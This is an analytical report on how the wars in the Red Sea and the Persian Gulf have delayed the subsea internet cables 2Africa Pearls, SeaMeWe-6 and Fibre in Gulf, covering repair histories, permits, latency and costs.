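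SEA-ME-WE 5 failed 11 km off the Pakistani coast in November 2026, and the repair took ten days, according to Tanner's *SEA-ME-WE 5 connectivity to Pakistan restored after latest failure*. Operators moved traffic to other links. Transworld, which brings both SEA-ME-WE 5 and 2Africa ashore, had warned customers that the repair might last until 6 December, Dunya News reported in *Pakistan may face slower internet speed until December 6* (2026). If 2Africa had been in service, Transworld could have sent traffic over it too, but the cable would have been only a partial substitute because it offers no short route to Europe without its Red Sea section.

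India has less at stake. Airtel, which landed Pearls in Mumbai, says the cable would bring India more than 100 Tbps of capacity. But BTW Media counted it as India's twentieth subsea cable, and Airtel has also landed SeaMeWe-6 in Mumbai and Chennai. The delay mostly means slower growth in capacity and fewer routes to Africa.

### Whether the outer sections can open first

Oman, Pakistan and India do not technically have to wait for Kuwait and Iraq to be connected, because engineers can usually isolate an unfinished branch of a subsea cable at its branching unit and power the rest of the system without it.

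The consortium has already opened 2Africa in sections. The section between South Africa and Kenya went live in June 2024, well over a year before the core system was complete. The route to Pakistan also looks suitable for opening separately. Nukta described it as running from Africa to Oman and then to Karachi, so it does not need to enter the Persian Gulf.

The announcement by e& is the best evidence of a partial opening. If Kalba is carrying traffic, a station at the other end must also be working, most likely in Africa or Oman, since the stations inside the Gulf were unfinished. But e& did not name that station, and "into service" could mean only that its own equipment was ready. In June the consortium's website still listed the whole of Pearls as "expected in 2026", with no separate date for any part.

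The remaining obstacles are probably commercial. ASN and the owners would have to test and accept the outer sections separately and agree on how to share costs while some members were still waiting for their landings. Those are ordinary negotiations, and Pakistan and India could well get their connections long before the Gulf does.

### How much a detour slows traffic

Until Pearls opens, some traffic between East Africa and South Asia will take a longer route. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so every extra 1,000 km adds about 5 milliseconds each way, or 10 milliseconds to a round trip.

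A user in Mombasa, Kenya, who opens a service hosted in Karachi is about 4,400 km from it in a straight line. The length of this part of 2Africa isn't public, but the cable must be longer than that, especially as it goes by way of Oman. Traffic could instead take the TEAMS cable to the UAE, about 5,000 km, and then the TW1 cable to Karachi, 1,254 km according to Dawn.

A worse alternative is to route traffic through Europe. Africa-1, a new cable that is to link Kenya and Pakistan with France, is 10,000 km long in total, according to The Express Tribune. Each leg of a trip from Kenya to France and back out to Karachi can be no longer than the cable, so the whole trip is at most 20,000 km.

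| Path from Mombasa to Karachi | Length | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, the theoretical minimum | 4,400 km | 44 ms |
| Through the UAE on TEAMS and TW1 | 6,254 km | 63 ms |
| Through France | up to 20,000 km | up to 200 ms |

These times cover only the light's journey through the fibre; network equipment adds more.

Pearls would save less than 19 ms compared with the route through the UAE, which hardly anyone would notice, but it could save up to about 150 ms compared with the route through France. A film would play equally well on either route, because the player downloads it ahead of time. An application that needs ten consecutive exchanges with the server would spend 0.6 seconds waiting on the UAE route and up to 2 seconds on the French one. The route a user gets depends largely on where the two networks have agreed to exchange traffic, and many African and Asian networks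 still do that in Europe.

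## The Red Sea: an unfinished section and slow repairs

The Gulf is the second place where conflict has stopped work on 2Africa. The first is the southern Red Sea, off Yemen, where the consortium planned to connect the European and East African sides of the loop. Several cables already in service there also broke in 2024 and 2025. Their repairs are the best evidence of how long cable work takes near a war.

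### The missing section

Meta announced the completion of the core system on 17 November 2025 without mentioning a gap. Bloomberg reported the same day, in an article republished by Insurance Journal (2025), that the southern Red Sea section was still unbuilt. A Meta spokesperson attributed this to a "range of operational factors, regulatory concerns, and geopolitical risk".

The risk is attacks by the Houthis, and the regulatory trouble is getting permits. The Houthis are an armed movement, backed by Iran, that controls Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and most of the north. They began attacking merchant ships in November 2023, saying they were acting in support of the Palestinians in Gaza. The internationally recognised government is based in Aden, in the south. Both authorities claim the right to decide who may work on cables in Yemeni waters, so a permit from one does not satisfy the other.

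American law makes the negotiations harder because the United States lists the Houthis as a terrorist organisation, and a company that bargains with or pays them risks breaking sanctions. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that some of the companies were considering asking the US Treasury for an exemption to deal with the Houthis directly, and also asking NATO for help. There is no sign that either idea led to a permit.

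The November article indicates that the Red Sea section did not exist. Bloomberg's March 2026 report, in Gulf Times, is less clear, because it said Meta had "stopped work" on the section, which could suggest a half-laid cable like the one in the Gulf. If the November article is right, a ship will have to lay the whole section, whereas much of the Gulf cable is already on the seabed.

At least three other new cables are stuck in the same place:

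- Africa-1
- Raman, the part of Google's Blue-Raman system that runs from Jordan to India
- India Europe Xpress, a cable from Mumbai to Italy led by the Indian operator Reliance Jio

SeaMeWe-6 had the same problem and looked for an alternative route through the Gulf. All these projects were still on hold in March 2026, according to Mauldin. Google confirmed a delay without giving a reason, and the telecoms companies behind the other cables declined to comment or did not reply. But so many different owners are unlikely to have run into unrelated problems in the same place, so the consortium probably did not cause 2Africa's trouble there.

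Mauldin told Bloomberg that the owners have already paid suppliers for installation and now also have to buy capacity on other cables. The owner of Aqua Comms, an Irish subsea cable firm, sold it at a discount in January 2025, citing, among other reasons, the "indefinite delay" to EMIC-1, which is part of 2Africa. Investors were therefore treating the delay as open-ended well before Meta publicly acknowledged it.

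### February 2024: the Rubymar's anchor

On 24 February 2024 three cables failed off Yemen: AAE-1, which runs 25,000 km between Asia and Europe; Seacom, which serves East and southern Africa; and Europe India Gateway (EIG). Some early reports counted four, a mistake that Stronge (2024), TeleGeography's head of research, traced to Seacom's other name, Tata TGN-Eurasia.

In mid-February Houthi missiles hit the Rubymar, a 172-metre cargo ship carrying 41,000 tons of fertiliser. The crew dropped an anchor and abandoned the ship, which drifted until it sank on 2 March. Nobody saw the accident, but Insurance Journal's *Houthi-Sunk Ship Seen as Likely Cause of Severed Red Sea Cables* (2024) reported that the White House and an industry group had both concluded that the anchor probably cut the cables.

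The timing of the failures is consistent with an anchor moving across the seabed, which would cut cables one after another. In *What Caused the Red Sea Submarine Cable Cuts?*, Doug Madory, an analyst at the network monitoring firm Kentik, worked out when each cable failed from when different networks lost their connections. East African networks that relied on Seacom had trouble at 09:46 UTC, and networks along AAE-1 had trouble about five minutes later.

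In July, the repairs revealed physical evidence of anchor damage, according to *Red Sea Cable Repairs Almost Complete* (2024), a blog post by Roderick Beck, a consultant who finds subsea capacity for telecoms companies. Beck had backed the anchor theory from the start, but the finding agrees with the other evidence. He explained that burying the cables had not protected them because the seabed there is mostly soft silt, and an anchor weighing five to ten tons sinks into it and ploughs through whatever lies below. 2Africa's deeper burial should help against fishing gear and lighter anchors, but it may not be enough against a large drifting ship.

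So the Houthis attacked the ship and damaged the cables by accident. In December 2023, a Telegram channel allied with them had hinted in a post that cables could become targets. The Houthi telecoms ministry disowned the post, and Madory pointed out that nobody had explained how the group would attack cables underwater.

HGC Global Communications, a Hong Kong company that used the cables, estimated that the breaks affected 25% of traffic in the region. Operators moved most of that traffic to other cables. No country lost its connection altogether, though people in India, Pakistan and parts of East Africa noticed worse service, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2024). EIG's failure made little difference because another break had already put it out of service in early December.

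The effect on a network depended on its suppliers. Most networks pay one or more larger carriers, called transit providers, to connect them to the rest of the internet. Djibouti Telecom lost one provider and shifted to another within minutes. A block of addresses at King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, a Saudi research institution, was reachable only through India's Tata and went offline when Seacom failed. Some routes disappeared as far away as Vietnam.

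### Why two days' work took five months

Repairing a cable is quick once a ship is in place. The crew lifts the damaged part to the surface, splices in a new length and lowers it again. Prenesh Padayachee, Seacom's chief digital officer, expected the ship to need about a week to reach the site and two days for each cable, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2024):

7 days + 3 × 2 days = 13 days

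Seacom had hoped to begin repairs early in the second quarter of 2024, Al Arabiya (2024) reported, but AAE-1 came back only in mid-July, nearly five months after the break. The other two cables followed soon afterwards. Roughly nine-tenths of the outage was spent waiting for repairs to start. TeleGeography's figure of six months for all three cables seems to be rounded up.

Much of the delay came from a dispute over who should represent TeleYemen, Yemen's telecoms company, in the AAE-1 consortium. TeleYemen had split into two branches, one in Aden under the recognised government and one in Sanaa under the Houthis. Its representative came from the Sanaa branch, and the government wanted to replace them with someone from Aden. When the consortium did not agree, the government withheld the permit for AAE-1 repairs, although in May it approved repairs to Seacom and EIG.

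The Aden branch went further and demanded that the repair company, E-Marine, provide a £10 million bank guarantee that its ship would not secretly repair AAE-1 while it was there to fix the other two cables. The telecoms ministry accepted this at first, but the cabinet decided that the guarantee was unnecessary. Meanwhile, the Houthis insisted that only they could authorise repairs.

E-Marine's ship, the Niwa, repaired AAE-1 first. *Damaged Subsea Cables Repaired in Red Sea* (Solon and Hatem, 2024) reported that it was unclear how the consortium got permission. The Houthi authorities later announced that their maritime agency had issued the permits for all three repairs, according to DCD, a data centre trade publication. The Houthis had a reason to help with AAE-1 in particular, because the branch of TeleYemen they controlled had a stake in it.

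Houthi attacks on shipping were increasing that summer, and in June the group had used a drone boat to sink a coal ship. The Niwa broke off at least one repair attempt in July before it finished. The repairs were possible because the Houthis had agreed to let the ship work and because it needed to stay for only a few days.

No such arrangement seems to exist for ships laying new cables, and those ships have to stay much longer. *Red Sea Roundup* (Lee, 2024) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of up to $150,000 a day to insure some cable ships near Yemen. At that rate, insurance would cost $300,000 for a two-day repair and $8.4 million for eight weeks of laying cable. A repair also restores a cable that already has paying customers.

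### September 2025: four cables

The second group of breaks began on 5 September 2025 and affected SEA-ME-WE 4 (SMW4), which links Southeast Asia with Europe; IMEWE, which links India with Europe; FALCON, which serves the Gulf states; and, again, EIG.

Nobody has established the cause. The most likely one is a merchant ship dragging its anchor, according to experts quoted in AP's *Commercial shipping likely cut Red Sea cables that disrupted internet access* (2025), but no investigator has publicly named a ship, unlike in the Rubymar case. Riviera reported that a representative of the recognised Yemeni government linked the breaks to Houthi attacks on shipping. The Houthis denied involvement.

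The location is also disputed. First reports put the breaks near Jeddah, in Saudi Arabia, but neither the Saudi authorities nor the cable companies confirmed this, according to Newsday. In *Here We Go Again* (2025), Beck wrote that three industry insiders had told him the breaks were in Yemeni coastal waters, about 100 metres down. Beck's version is more convincing. He had heard that service was normal in Egypt and Saudi Arabia but badly affected in the Gulf states and Pakistan, which fits a break further south. The slow repairs fit too, since repairs off Jeddah would have needed a permit from Saudi Arabia, not from Yemen's two rival authorities.

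Media coverage focused on Microsoft because it was the company that warned its customers. Its cloud service, Azure, stayed up but became slower on some routes between Europe and India. *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again* (Madory, 2025) reports that Kentik's measurements indicated competitors had suffered at least as much. Amazon's connection between Mumbai and Frankfurt was slower for days, as were links from its data centres in Bahrain. Google's connections from Doha and Tel Aviv to India also slowed.

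The UAE's two main operators each lost two transit providers soon after 22:30 UTC. Traffic from the Swedish carrier Arelion to du, one of the two operators, fell to zero. Several Indian operators lost providers in the same 15 minutes, and part of Yemen's Houthi-run network switched to a satellite link. One network in Aden had lost a provider seven hours earlier, so the four cables may not all have broken at once.

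Yet total traffic in the affected countries hardly changed, because newer cables on the same route, such as SEA-ME-WE 5, AAE-1 and PEACE, kept working. The four broken cables were also small by current standards. Beck put their combined capacity at about 44 Tbps, roughly a quarter of the 168 Tbps on 2Africa's western trunk. Countries that relied on the older cables were affected more. Pakistan depends heavily on three of the four, and authorities in Kuwait reported disruption from the loss of FALCON.

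### The repairs and the fourth cable

All four cables were still out of service in January 2026, Beck wrote in *Subsea Cable Updates For Africa In 2026* (2026). Persistent rumours of repairs that month puzzled him. Oman's government and its operator Omantel had been negotiating with the Houthis for a long-term promise not to fire on repair ships. By Beck's account, those talks collapsed after an Israeli air strike killed the Houthi prime minister. In December, TeleGeography's analysts had also described permits off Yemen as extremely difficult to get and some systems as stranded indefinitely, Miller reported in *What to Know About Transport Networks in 2026* (2025).

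The rumours were roughly right. Mauldin wrote on 13 March that repairs to three of the cables took five months, which puts their return around early February. The fourth was still broken.

Mauldin did not name the fourth cable. A reader of Beck's blog recalled a LinkedIn post that has since disappeared, in which FLAG said its FALCON cable was working again. Beck confirmed that FLAG had made the announcement and then gone silent. If the announcement was correct, the fourth cable is SMW4, IMEWE or EIG, but the post's disappearance makes it weak evidence. No later report of a repair has turned up. If the cable is still out of service in December 2026, the outage has lasted 15 months.

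Bloomberg's March 2026 article gives a different date for these breaks. Citing Mauldin, it reports that "Houthi strikes in early 2025" had damaged cables that were repaired only within the previous four months. Mauldin's own article, published a day later, dates the breaks to September 2025, and his date is correct. Five months after September is February 2026, which falls within Bloomberg's four-month window. The cables known to have been out of service in early 2025 were restored far too early to fit that window. According to a Gulf News (2025) timeline, PEACE broke in March 2025 and was working again that month, while AAE-1, cut in December 2024, returned to service on 7 April.

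"Houthi strikes" are also a doubtful cause, because experts blamed an ordinary merchant ship. The article may confuse the 2025 breaks with those of 2024, since it dates the anchor damage from a ship hit by missiles to "last year", when it happened two years earlier.

A repair in another part of the Red Sea suggests how much the conflict slows this work. In early 2020 a large merchant ship's anchor cut FALCON off Egypt. E-Marine's repair ship arrived on 5 February for clearance and final permits, and the cable was back in service eight days later, according to Capacity.

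| Cables and date of break | Location | Time out of service |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON, January 2020 | Off Egypt | 35 days |
| AAE-1, Seacom and EIG, February 2024 | Off Yemen | About 5 months |
| AAE-1, December 2024 | Red Sea, exact position unclear | About 4 months |
| PEACE, March 2025 | 1,450 km from Zafarana, Egypt | 22 days |
| SMW4, IMEWE, EIG and FALCON, September 2025 | Probably off Yemen | 5 months for three; the fourth still out in March 2026 |

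Five cases are too few for a reliable average, and the figure for EIG in 2024 leaves out its earlier break. Even so, the two repairs outside Yemeni waters took about a month or less, and the two groups off Yemen took about five times as long.

### What happened when the attacks eased

Houthi attacks on ships declined after the ceasefire in Gaza in October 2025. By February 2026, container lines were restarting services through the Red Sea, according to *Red Sea shipping reopens, but renewed Houthi threats keep route uncertainty high* (Nastali, 2026). Three of the four broken cables returned to service at about the same time, but no one had resumed laying the new cables by mid-March.

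It is impossible to tell how much longer the wait would have been in a lasting peace, because the fighting in Yemen flared up again. *Yemen warns Bab Al Mandeb is at risk* (Massoud, 2026) reported that the Houthis captured the country's entire Red Sea coast in September 2026. Government forces then regained some of it, but withdrew from the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the sea's southern end, on 15 November to defend Aden. That left the Houthis in control of Perim Island, from which they can send armed speedboats to board ships, according to *Houthis Recapture Positions Overlooking the Bab el Mandeb* (The Maritime Executive, 2026).

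Merchant ships were nevertheless using the route again because the Houthis had said they would attack only ships linked to Saudi Arabia and Israel. Shipping companies can email a Houthi office to apply for a permit to pass, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Shippers wishing to cross Bab al-Mandab email Houthis for permits*.

A similar email would not be enough for 2Africa. One armed group now controls the whole shore, which may make it easier to identify who could stop a cable ship. But the recognised government can still refuse a permit, and American sanctions still apply. The consortium also includes center3, whose Saudi parent might count as the kind of link the Houthis have threatened to attack.

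### How far this is a guide to the Gulf

In both seas, cargo ships returned well before cable laying did. Work on Pearls does not appear to have restarted during the Gulf ceasefire of April to July 2026 either, so a truce of a few months seems too short for laying to resume. The Red Sea has had no lasting settlement, so there is no figure from it for how long laying takes to resume after one.

Permits should be much less of a problem in the Gulf. Qatar, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq each have one recognised government and a local company waiting for the cable. ASN had also laid much of Pearls before the war, so it presumably had most of the permits it needed. Some may have to be renewed, and permission to enter a country's waters can take a month or more even in peacetime, according to a cable ship operator quoted in Scientific American's *Iran’s cable threats expose the aging fleet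 that fixes the Internet*. That is still far shorter than the wait off Yemen. If the war ended and insurers were satisfied, the Gulf section could well be finished before the Red Sea section, which has waited longer.

The middle of the Red Sea is more than 2,000 metres deep, so anchors mainly threaten cables in its shallower parts, such as the waters off Yemen. But almost all of the Persian Gulf is shallow enough for a large ship's anchor to reach the bottom. A tanker that lost power after an attack could drift with its anchor dragging, as the Rubymar did, and damage the cable nearly anywhere along the Gulf route.

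The unfinished parts of Pearls are exposed to this as well, and damage to them might go unnoticed for a while. Customers of a working cable lose traffic within seconds of a break, but the owners of an unconnected length may discover a break only when technicians test the line. The estimate that some Gulf projects were 90% complete dates from April and doesn't reflect any later changes on the seabed.

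A repair ship can enter the Red Sea from the Suez Canal or the Gulf of Aden, but it can enter the Persian Gulf only through the Strait of Hormuz. In March, just one of E-Marine's five ships was inside the Gulf. One ship can do a lot if it is safe. The Niwa, for example, repaired three cables in a few weeks. But if the ship in the Gulf broke down or ran out of spare cable, its replacement would have to pass through the strait.

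## Two other cables planned through the Gulf: SeaMeWe-6 and Fibre in Gulf

Before the war, companies that could not lay cable past Yemen saw the Persian Gulf as an alternative route. The Gulf has no other outlet to the sea, but a cable can enter through the Strait of Hormuz, land in Bahrain or Iraq, and connect to fibre that crosses Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Gulf Times reported that the Gulf was a popular substitute for the Red Sea until the fighting began, and the German Marshall Fund commentary says it had seemed safe.

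Two large cable projects besides Pearls depended on the Gulf. SeaMeWe-6, a cable from Singapore to France, was replanned to detour through the Gulf. The Qatari operator Ooredoo designed Fibre in Gulf (FIG) for the Gulf from the start.

### SeaMeWe-6: owners, builder and first route

SeaMeWe-6 belongs to the same series as the SMW4 and SEA-ME-WE 5 cables. It has 16 owners, including Microsoft, Orange, Singtel, China Unicom and Bahrain's Batelco, according to *SeaMeWe-6*, an entry in TeleGeography's online Submarine Cable Map. Orange and Telecom Egypt also belong to the 2Africa consortium, while Bharti Airtel and Transworld, two other SeaMeWe-6 owners, land 2Africa Pearls in India and Pakistan. For these companies, each cable was partly a backup for the other, and the war stopped work on both.

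The American company SubCom is building SeaMeWe-6 under a contract worth about $600 million, won after the US government intervened, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Geopolitical tensions arise in Asia over subsea fiber optic cable projects*. When the contract came into force in February 2022, SubCom (2022) gave the length as 19,200 km, with 12 landings. The map now shows 21,700 km and 17 landings in 15 countries. The design capacity is 126 Tbps, at 12.6 Tbps per fibre pair, which implies ten pairs.

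Converge Digest's *SEA-ME-WE 6 undersea cable system plans* describes the three parts of the original route. The first ran under the sea from Singapore to Ras Ghareb, on Egypt's Red Sea coast. The second crossed Egypt by land to Port Said, and the third continued under the sea to Marseille. The system was due to open in the first quarter of 2025.

### The detour through Bahrain

The consortium already had a branch into the Gulf when it needed a detour. Batelco joined in February 2023, according to the SAMENA Council, a regional telecoms association. The Houthis began attacking merchant ships nine months later, so the consortium cannot have originally brought the cable to Bahrain to avoid them. Batelco calls its part Al Khaleej and owns the landings in Bahrain, Oman, Qatar and the UAE, as well as extra fibre pairs between Bahrain and Oman. The branch probably accounts for much of the added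 length.

Bahrain is roughly 1,300 km from Jeddah, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. If the consortium could lease fibre across that distance, a branch built to serve Bahrain could carry traffic between Asia and Europe. Mauldin outlines this plan, with traffic going up the Gulf to Bahrain, across Saudi Arabia by land and on to Europe.

Beck, the capacity consultant, wrote in *SMW6 RFS 2Q2026* (2025) that the main line would land in Bahrain and Kuwait, and that the overland section would follow the highway through Riyadh to Jeddah. This is cheaper than opening a new corridor, but Beck still expected the Saudi capacity to be very expensive. He also wrote that the consortium hoped to complete the Red Sea section later.

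The Kuwaiti landing is doubtful. TeleGeography's map does not list one, and Mauldin mentions only Bahrain. Beck may have been thinking of Khaleej North. TechAfrica News' *Beyon and SubCom Launch 800km Subsea Cable to Boost Gulf Connectivity* (2025) describes it as an 800 km extension from Bahrain to Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq that Batelco's parent company announced in July 2025. The consortium does not appear to have published the detour, and the map still lists the original landings in Djibouti and on the Red Sea coasts of Saudi Arabia and Egypt.

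The detour would avoid only the southern Red Sea. Traffic would still have to travel from the Saudi coast to Egypt, presumably by cable through the northern Red Sea, where the Houthis have much less influence. The detour would also make the cable depend on the Strait of Hormuz, which ships could still use freely in 2025.

### Where SeaMeWe-6 stands

Work on SeaMeWe-6 had stopped by 12 March 2026, according to the Bloomberg report in Gulf Times. A day later, Mauldin wrote only that it "appears to be delayed". Neither specified which work was affected. SubCom is building the cable, so ASN's force majeure notices would not apply. SubCom does not appear to have announced a notice of its own.

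The Gulf part was probably far from ready. In November 2025, four months before the war, Batelco signed an agreement for landing works in Bahrain that had yet to be built, including the beach manhole, the underground chamber where a subsea cable joins the land cable (Batelco, 2025). How much cable SubCom had laid in the Gulf is not public. The SAMENA Council gives the second quarter of 2026 as Al Khaleej's expected completion date, so it was probably not in service when the fighting began, although EnterpriseAM listed it in March among the region's recent cable links.

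SeaMeWe-6 had reached both Egyptian coasts by July 2025, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Telecom Egypt and SubCom Complete Dual Landings for SEA-ME-WE-6 Subsea Cable* (2025), and Airtel and Transworld had also brought it ashore in India and Pakistan. The main gap is between these landings, where the consortium can't complete either the route past Yemen or the one through Hormuz.

That gap affects some owners less than others. Airtel has private fibre pairs between Singapore and India, which don't pass through the Gulf. Bangladesh's state-backed cable company gets 7,100 of its 7,200 gigabits per second through Singapore and Chennai, according to DigiBanglaTech's *BSCCPLC Refutes ‘Misleading’ Internet Infrastructure Report* (2026). The company could use the eastern part of SeaMeWe-6 for years without a connection to France. Batelco's own landings, by contrast, are nearly all inside the Gulf.

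TeleGeography's map now gives 2027 as the opening date. The target had already slipped from early 2025 to the second quarter of 2026 before the war, so the new date adds at least six months. The map gives no reason for the change, and the consortium does not appear to have announced a date or a new route since March. The Bangladeshi company's May statement discussed the risks in Hormuz and the Red Sea at length but included no new date.

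### Fibre in Gulf

FIG has one owner, Ooredoo, which hired ASN in January 2025 to build it. The cable would link Qatar, Oman, the UAE, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq, with up to 24 fibre pairs and 720 Tbps, according to Zawya's *Ooredoo Group to build one of the largest international submarine cables*. That is 30 Tbps per pair, more than twice as much as SeaMeWe-6. FIG is almost 2,000 km long, less than a tenth of the length of SeaMeWe-6, and a shorter cable can usually carry more on each pair because the light passes through fewer amplifiers, each of which adds noise.

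The cost is harder to pin down. Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf’s AI boom is driving the race to control the data*, reports that Ooredoo is investing over $500 million in FIG. But DW's *Gulf region aims to become digital data hub* (2025) describes a $500 million Ooredoo budget for land cables from Oman through Iraq and Turkey to Europe. Dividing by length helps here:

FIG: $500 million ÷ 2,000 km = $250,000 per km

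SeaMeWe-6: $600 million ÷ 19,200 km = $31,250 per km

FIG has more fibre pairs and must be buried along most of its route, but these differences would hardly make it eight times as expensive. The $500 million more likely covers the subsea cable, landing stations and land links.

Ooredoo gave no opening date at the launch, according to Developing Telecoms' *Ooredoo and ASN to build subsea cable for GCC counties and Iraq*. By August 2026, the cable was due to open in late 2027. Ooredoo's chief executive, Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo, told Fortune that month that the company could not get cable-laying ships through Hormuz, but was still buying cable, surveying the seabed "in other areas" and building land routes. Some markets, such as Iraq, were "somewhat put on hold or delayed", he said.

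In March, Total Telecom and EnterpriseAM both reported that FIG was on hold, but the project had no known cable on the seabed. The war could therefore delay surveys and future cable laying, but Ooredoo continued to sign agreements. In May, it chose du to land the cable in the UAE, according to TechAfrica News' *Ooredoo and du Drive Next-Gen Connectivity With Landmark Subsea Cable Deployment* (2026).

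Iraq also remained part of the plan. In September an Iraqi state company agreed to let Ooredoo's traffic cross the country towards Europe, according to *Transit Cable Deal Links Gulf to Europe via Iraq* (Lee, 2026). *New Fibre Route to Link Gulf and Europe via Iraq* (Lee, 2026) reported that a month later Ooredoo signed a dark fibre agreement with the Iraqi company iQ Networks. Dark fibre comes without equipment at its ends, so the customer installs its own. The route still needs official approvals. Neither agreement depends on a cable ship entering the Gulf, so neither is evidence that work on the subsea part has resumed.

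The late 2027 date looks optimistic. A ship that buries cable at half a kilometre an hour would need 4,000 hours, or about 167 days, to lay 2,000 km without a break. A single ship would therefore have to start by about mid-2027, after crews had surveyed the remaining seabed and checked it for debris. ASN could use two ships, but it has only four that lay cable.

### The three projects compared

The three cables that TeleGeography counted as under construction in the strait in early November are presumably these three projects.

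| | Pearls | SeaMeWe-6 (Gulf part) | Fibre in Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | ASN | SubCom | ASN |
| Stage when the war began | Much of the cable on the seabed, some stations unconnected | Bahrain landing works agreed; cable laid in the Gulf unknown | Planning and surveys; no known cable laid |
| Landings inside the Gulf | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 | At least 4 of 7 countries |
| Need for Hormuz | To serve five Gulf countries | To serve three Gulf countries and as a detour to Europe | To join the Gulf states to Oman and open a route through Iraq |
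| Latest public date | 2026, not updated | 2027 | Late 2027 |

Pearls is the closest to completion. According to Kaye, in *Bahrain joins global subsea network as stc lands 2Africa Pearls cable*, it came ashore in Bahrain, near the Seef district, on 4 June, presumably in a year before the war. Little work may remain, but its owners have the most money invested in the Gulf and the least freedom to change their plans. The Saudi group stc had put $205 million into the Bahraini part alone, Kaye reports.

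Pearls and FIG both need ASN's ships, so a delay to Pearls could delay FIG even after the strait is safe. ASN would have good reason to finish Pearls first, since a nearly complete cable can start earning revenue sooner. SeaMeWe-6 doesn't depend on ASN's ships because its supplier is SubCom. But SubCom is American, and its ships would be an obvious target for Iran, which has singled out vessels linked to the United States.

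### Why a plan can change and a laid cable cannot

Manufacturers build each subsea cable for a particular route. A survey determines how long each section is, where the branching units go and which parts need heavy armour against anchors. Before manufacture, the owners can change the route and design by paying for new surveys, engineering and permits. Afterwards, they may be left with expensive equipment that is unsuitable for another route.

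Recovering cable from the seabed is also physically difficult. A ship can lift old cable, but in the Gulf it would have to free the buried parts, work around pipelines and avoid damaging the cable as it came up, all in waters that were too dangerous for laying to continue. Owners would normally leave the cable where it is.

Cost also gives owners a reason to wait if they have already built most of a Gulf route. Suppose a route through the Gulf costs $100 million and an alternative costs $130 million. Before work begins, choosing the alternative adds $30 million. If the owners have already spent $90 million on the Gulf route, they can finish it for another $10 million or start again for $130 million. They may reasonably wait a long time to finish the Gulf route, even while paying for capacity on other cables, especially if they expect the war to end.

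SeaMeWe-6 is already partly laid, so its owners can change only the middle of its route. It also has the most to gain from a new plan, because its main purpose is to connect Singapore with France, and the Gulf is only one possible route. The cable is due to land at Muscat, outside the Strait of Hormuz, and Beck first guessed that the detour would start in Oman and cross the Saudi desert. That route would avoid the strait, but Bahrain, Qatar and Abu Dhabi would still have to wait for their branch.

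Ooredoo could change the order of FIG's landings or replace a subsea section with a land link. But Doha, Manama and Kuwait City all lie inside the strait, and a cable that left them out would no longer serve the purpose Ooredoo designed it for.

### What the owners have changed

No owner of these three cables appears to have announced a new subsea route or construction contract because of the war. The only visible change to an opening date is SeaMeWe-6's move to 2027. The war is a likely cause, but it may not be the only one, because the cable's Red Sea section is also unfinished.

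Ooredoo has changed the order of its work, moving ahead on land while the sea was closed. Fakhroo openly attributed the delay in the subsea work to the strait. Ooredoo had planned the land link through Iraq before the war, so the route is not new.

In June, during the ceasefire, Mauldin told the Financial Times that all cable projects in the strait and the Gulf were "delayed indefinitely", according to Startmag's *The submarine cable blockade threatens the Gulf’s tech ambitions*. Ryan Sher, chief operating officer of WIOCC, said in the same report that laying would stay "on pause" until there were concrete security guarantees. WIOCC belongs to the 2Africa consortium, whose members have rarely commented publicly, and other African operators have been silent. According to the report, cable ships had also moved to other jobs and might take many months to return. The renewed fighting in July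 must have lengthened that wait.

Newer projects show no clearer choice of route. WorldLink, a $700 million cable from the UAE to Turkey through Iraq, was announced in February, just before the war. S&P Global (2026) wrote that the war and the closure of the strait might affect its timetable, but its backers do not appear to have published a new one. The Emirati operator du has agreed to land cables on both sides of the strait. A month before it agreed to land FIG, it agreed to land SING, a cable from Singapore due in 2030, at Kalba on the Gulf of Oman, according to MEA Tech Watch's *du partners with Datawave to land SING submarine cable in UAE* (2026). SING can reach the UAE without passing through Hormuz, but it will serve Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Iraq only if land links carry its traffic onwards.

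## The cables already working in the Strait of Hormuz

While the three new projects are on hold, Gulf countries rely on older cables that already carry traffic through the strait. A break in one of these cables interrupts service people already use, whereas the stalled projects only delay new capacity. The war also makes breaks harder to repair.

### The cables and their owners

Counts of the working cables range from three to seven. Noon Post, a Middle Eastern news site, counts three systems that cross the strait directly: AAE-1, FALCON and Gulf Bridge International (GBI). The National reported that the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an industry body, counts five active segments. The counts differ partly because one system can have several segments. Tata's TGN-Gulf is a fourth system that serves the Gulf states. Steptoe, an American law firm, also counts five cables, but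 it includes SEA-ME-WE 5, which probably doesn't belong because its landings in Oman and the UAE are on the Gulf of Oman. In October, a Revolutionary Guards official spoke of seven cables, which may include unfinished ones.

| Cable | Owner | Countries served in and around the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| AAE-1 | A group including China Unicom, Ooredoo, center3, e&, Omantel, PCCW and Reliance Jio | Qatar, through the strait; the UAE and Oman, outside it |
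| FALCON | Global Cloud Xchange, also known as FLAG | Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Qatar, the UAE, Oman and Iran |
| GBI | Gulf Bridge International | The same eight countries |
| TGN-Gulf | Tata Communications, of India | Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Qatar, the UAE and Oman |

Only a branch of AAE-1 passes through the strait, according to Middle East Monitor (2026). The main line, from Southeast Asia to Europe, stays outside the Gulf, so a break in the branch would affect Qatar but not traffic between Asia and Europe. FALCON and GBI serve more of the Gulf and are the only two of the four cables that reach Kuwait and Iraq.

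### Whose waters the cables cross

Most cable owners did not want to depend on Iran for a permit, so they kept to the Omani side of the strait. A researcher at the Habtoor Research Center in the UAE, cited in the CNN report *Iran eyes a new source of power* (Salem and Tamimi, 2026), attributes the route to long-standing security risks with Iran. The strait is about 39 km wide at its narrowest point, and each country claims 22 km of sea, so there are no international waters in between that a cable could use. Because the cables lie close together, one dragging anchor could damage several, as the Rubymar's did off Yemen.

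Sources disagree about whether every cable avoids Iranian waters. In March, Mauldin of TeleGeography wrote that all of them pass through the strait in Omani waters. In May, however, he told CNN that two of them, FALCON and GBI, cross Iranian territorial waters. The law firm Steptoe says these two run through Iranian as well as Omani waters, but it and other later accounts may have repeated Mauldin, so they add little independent support.

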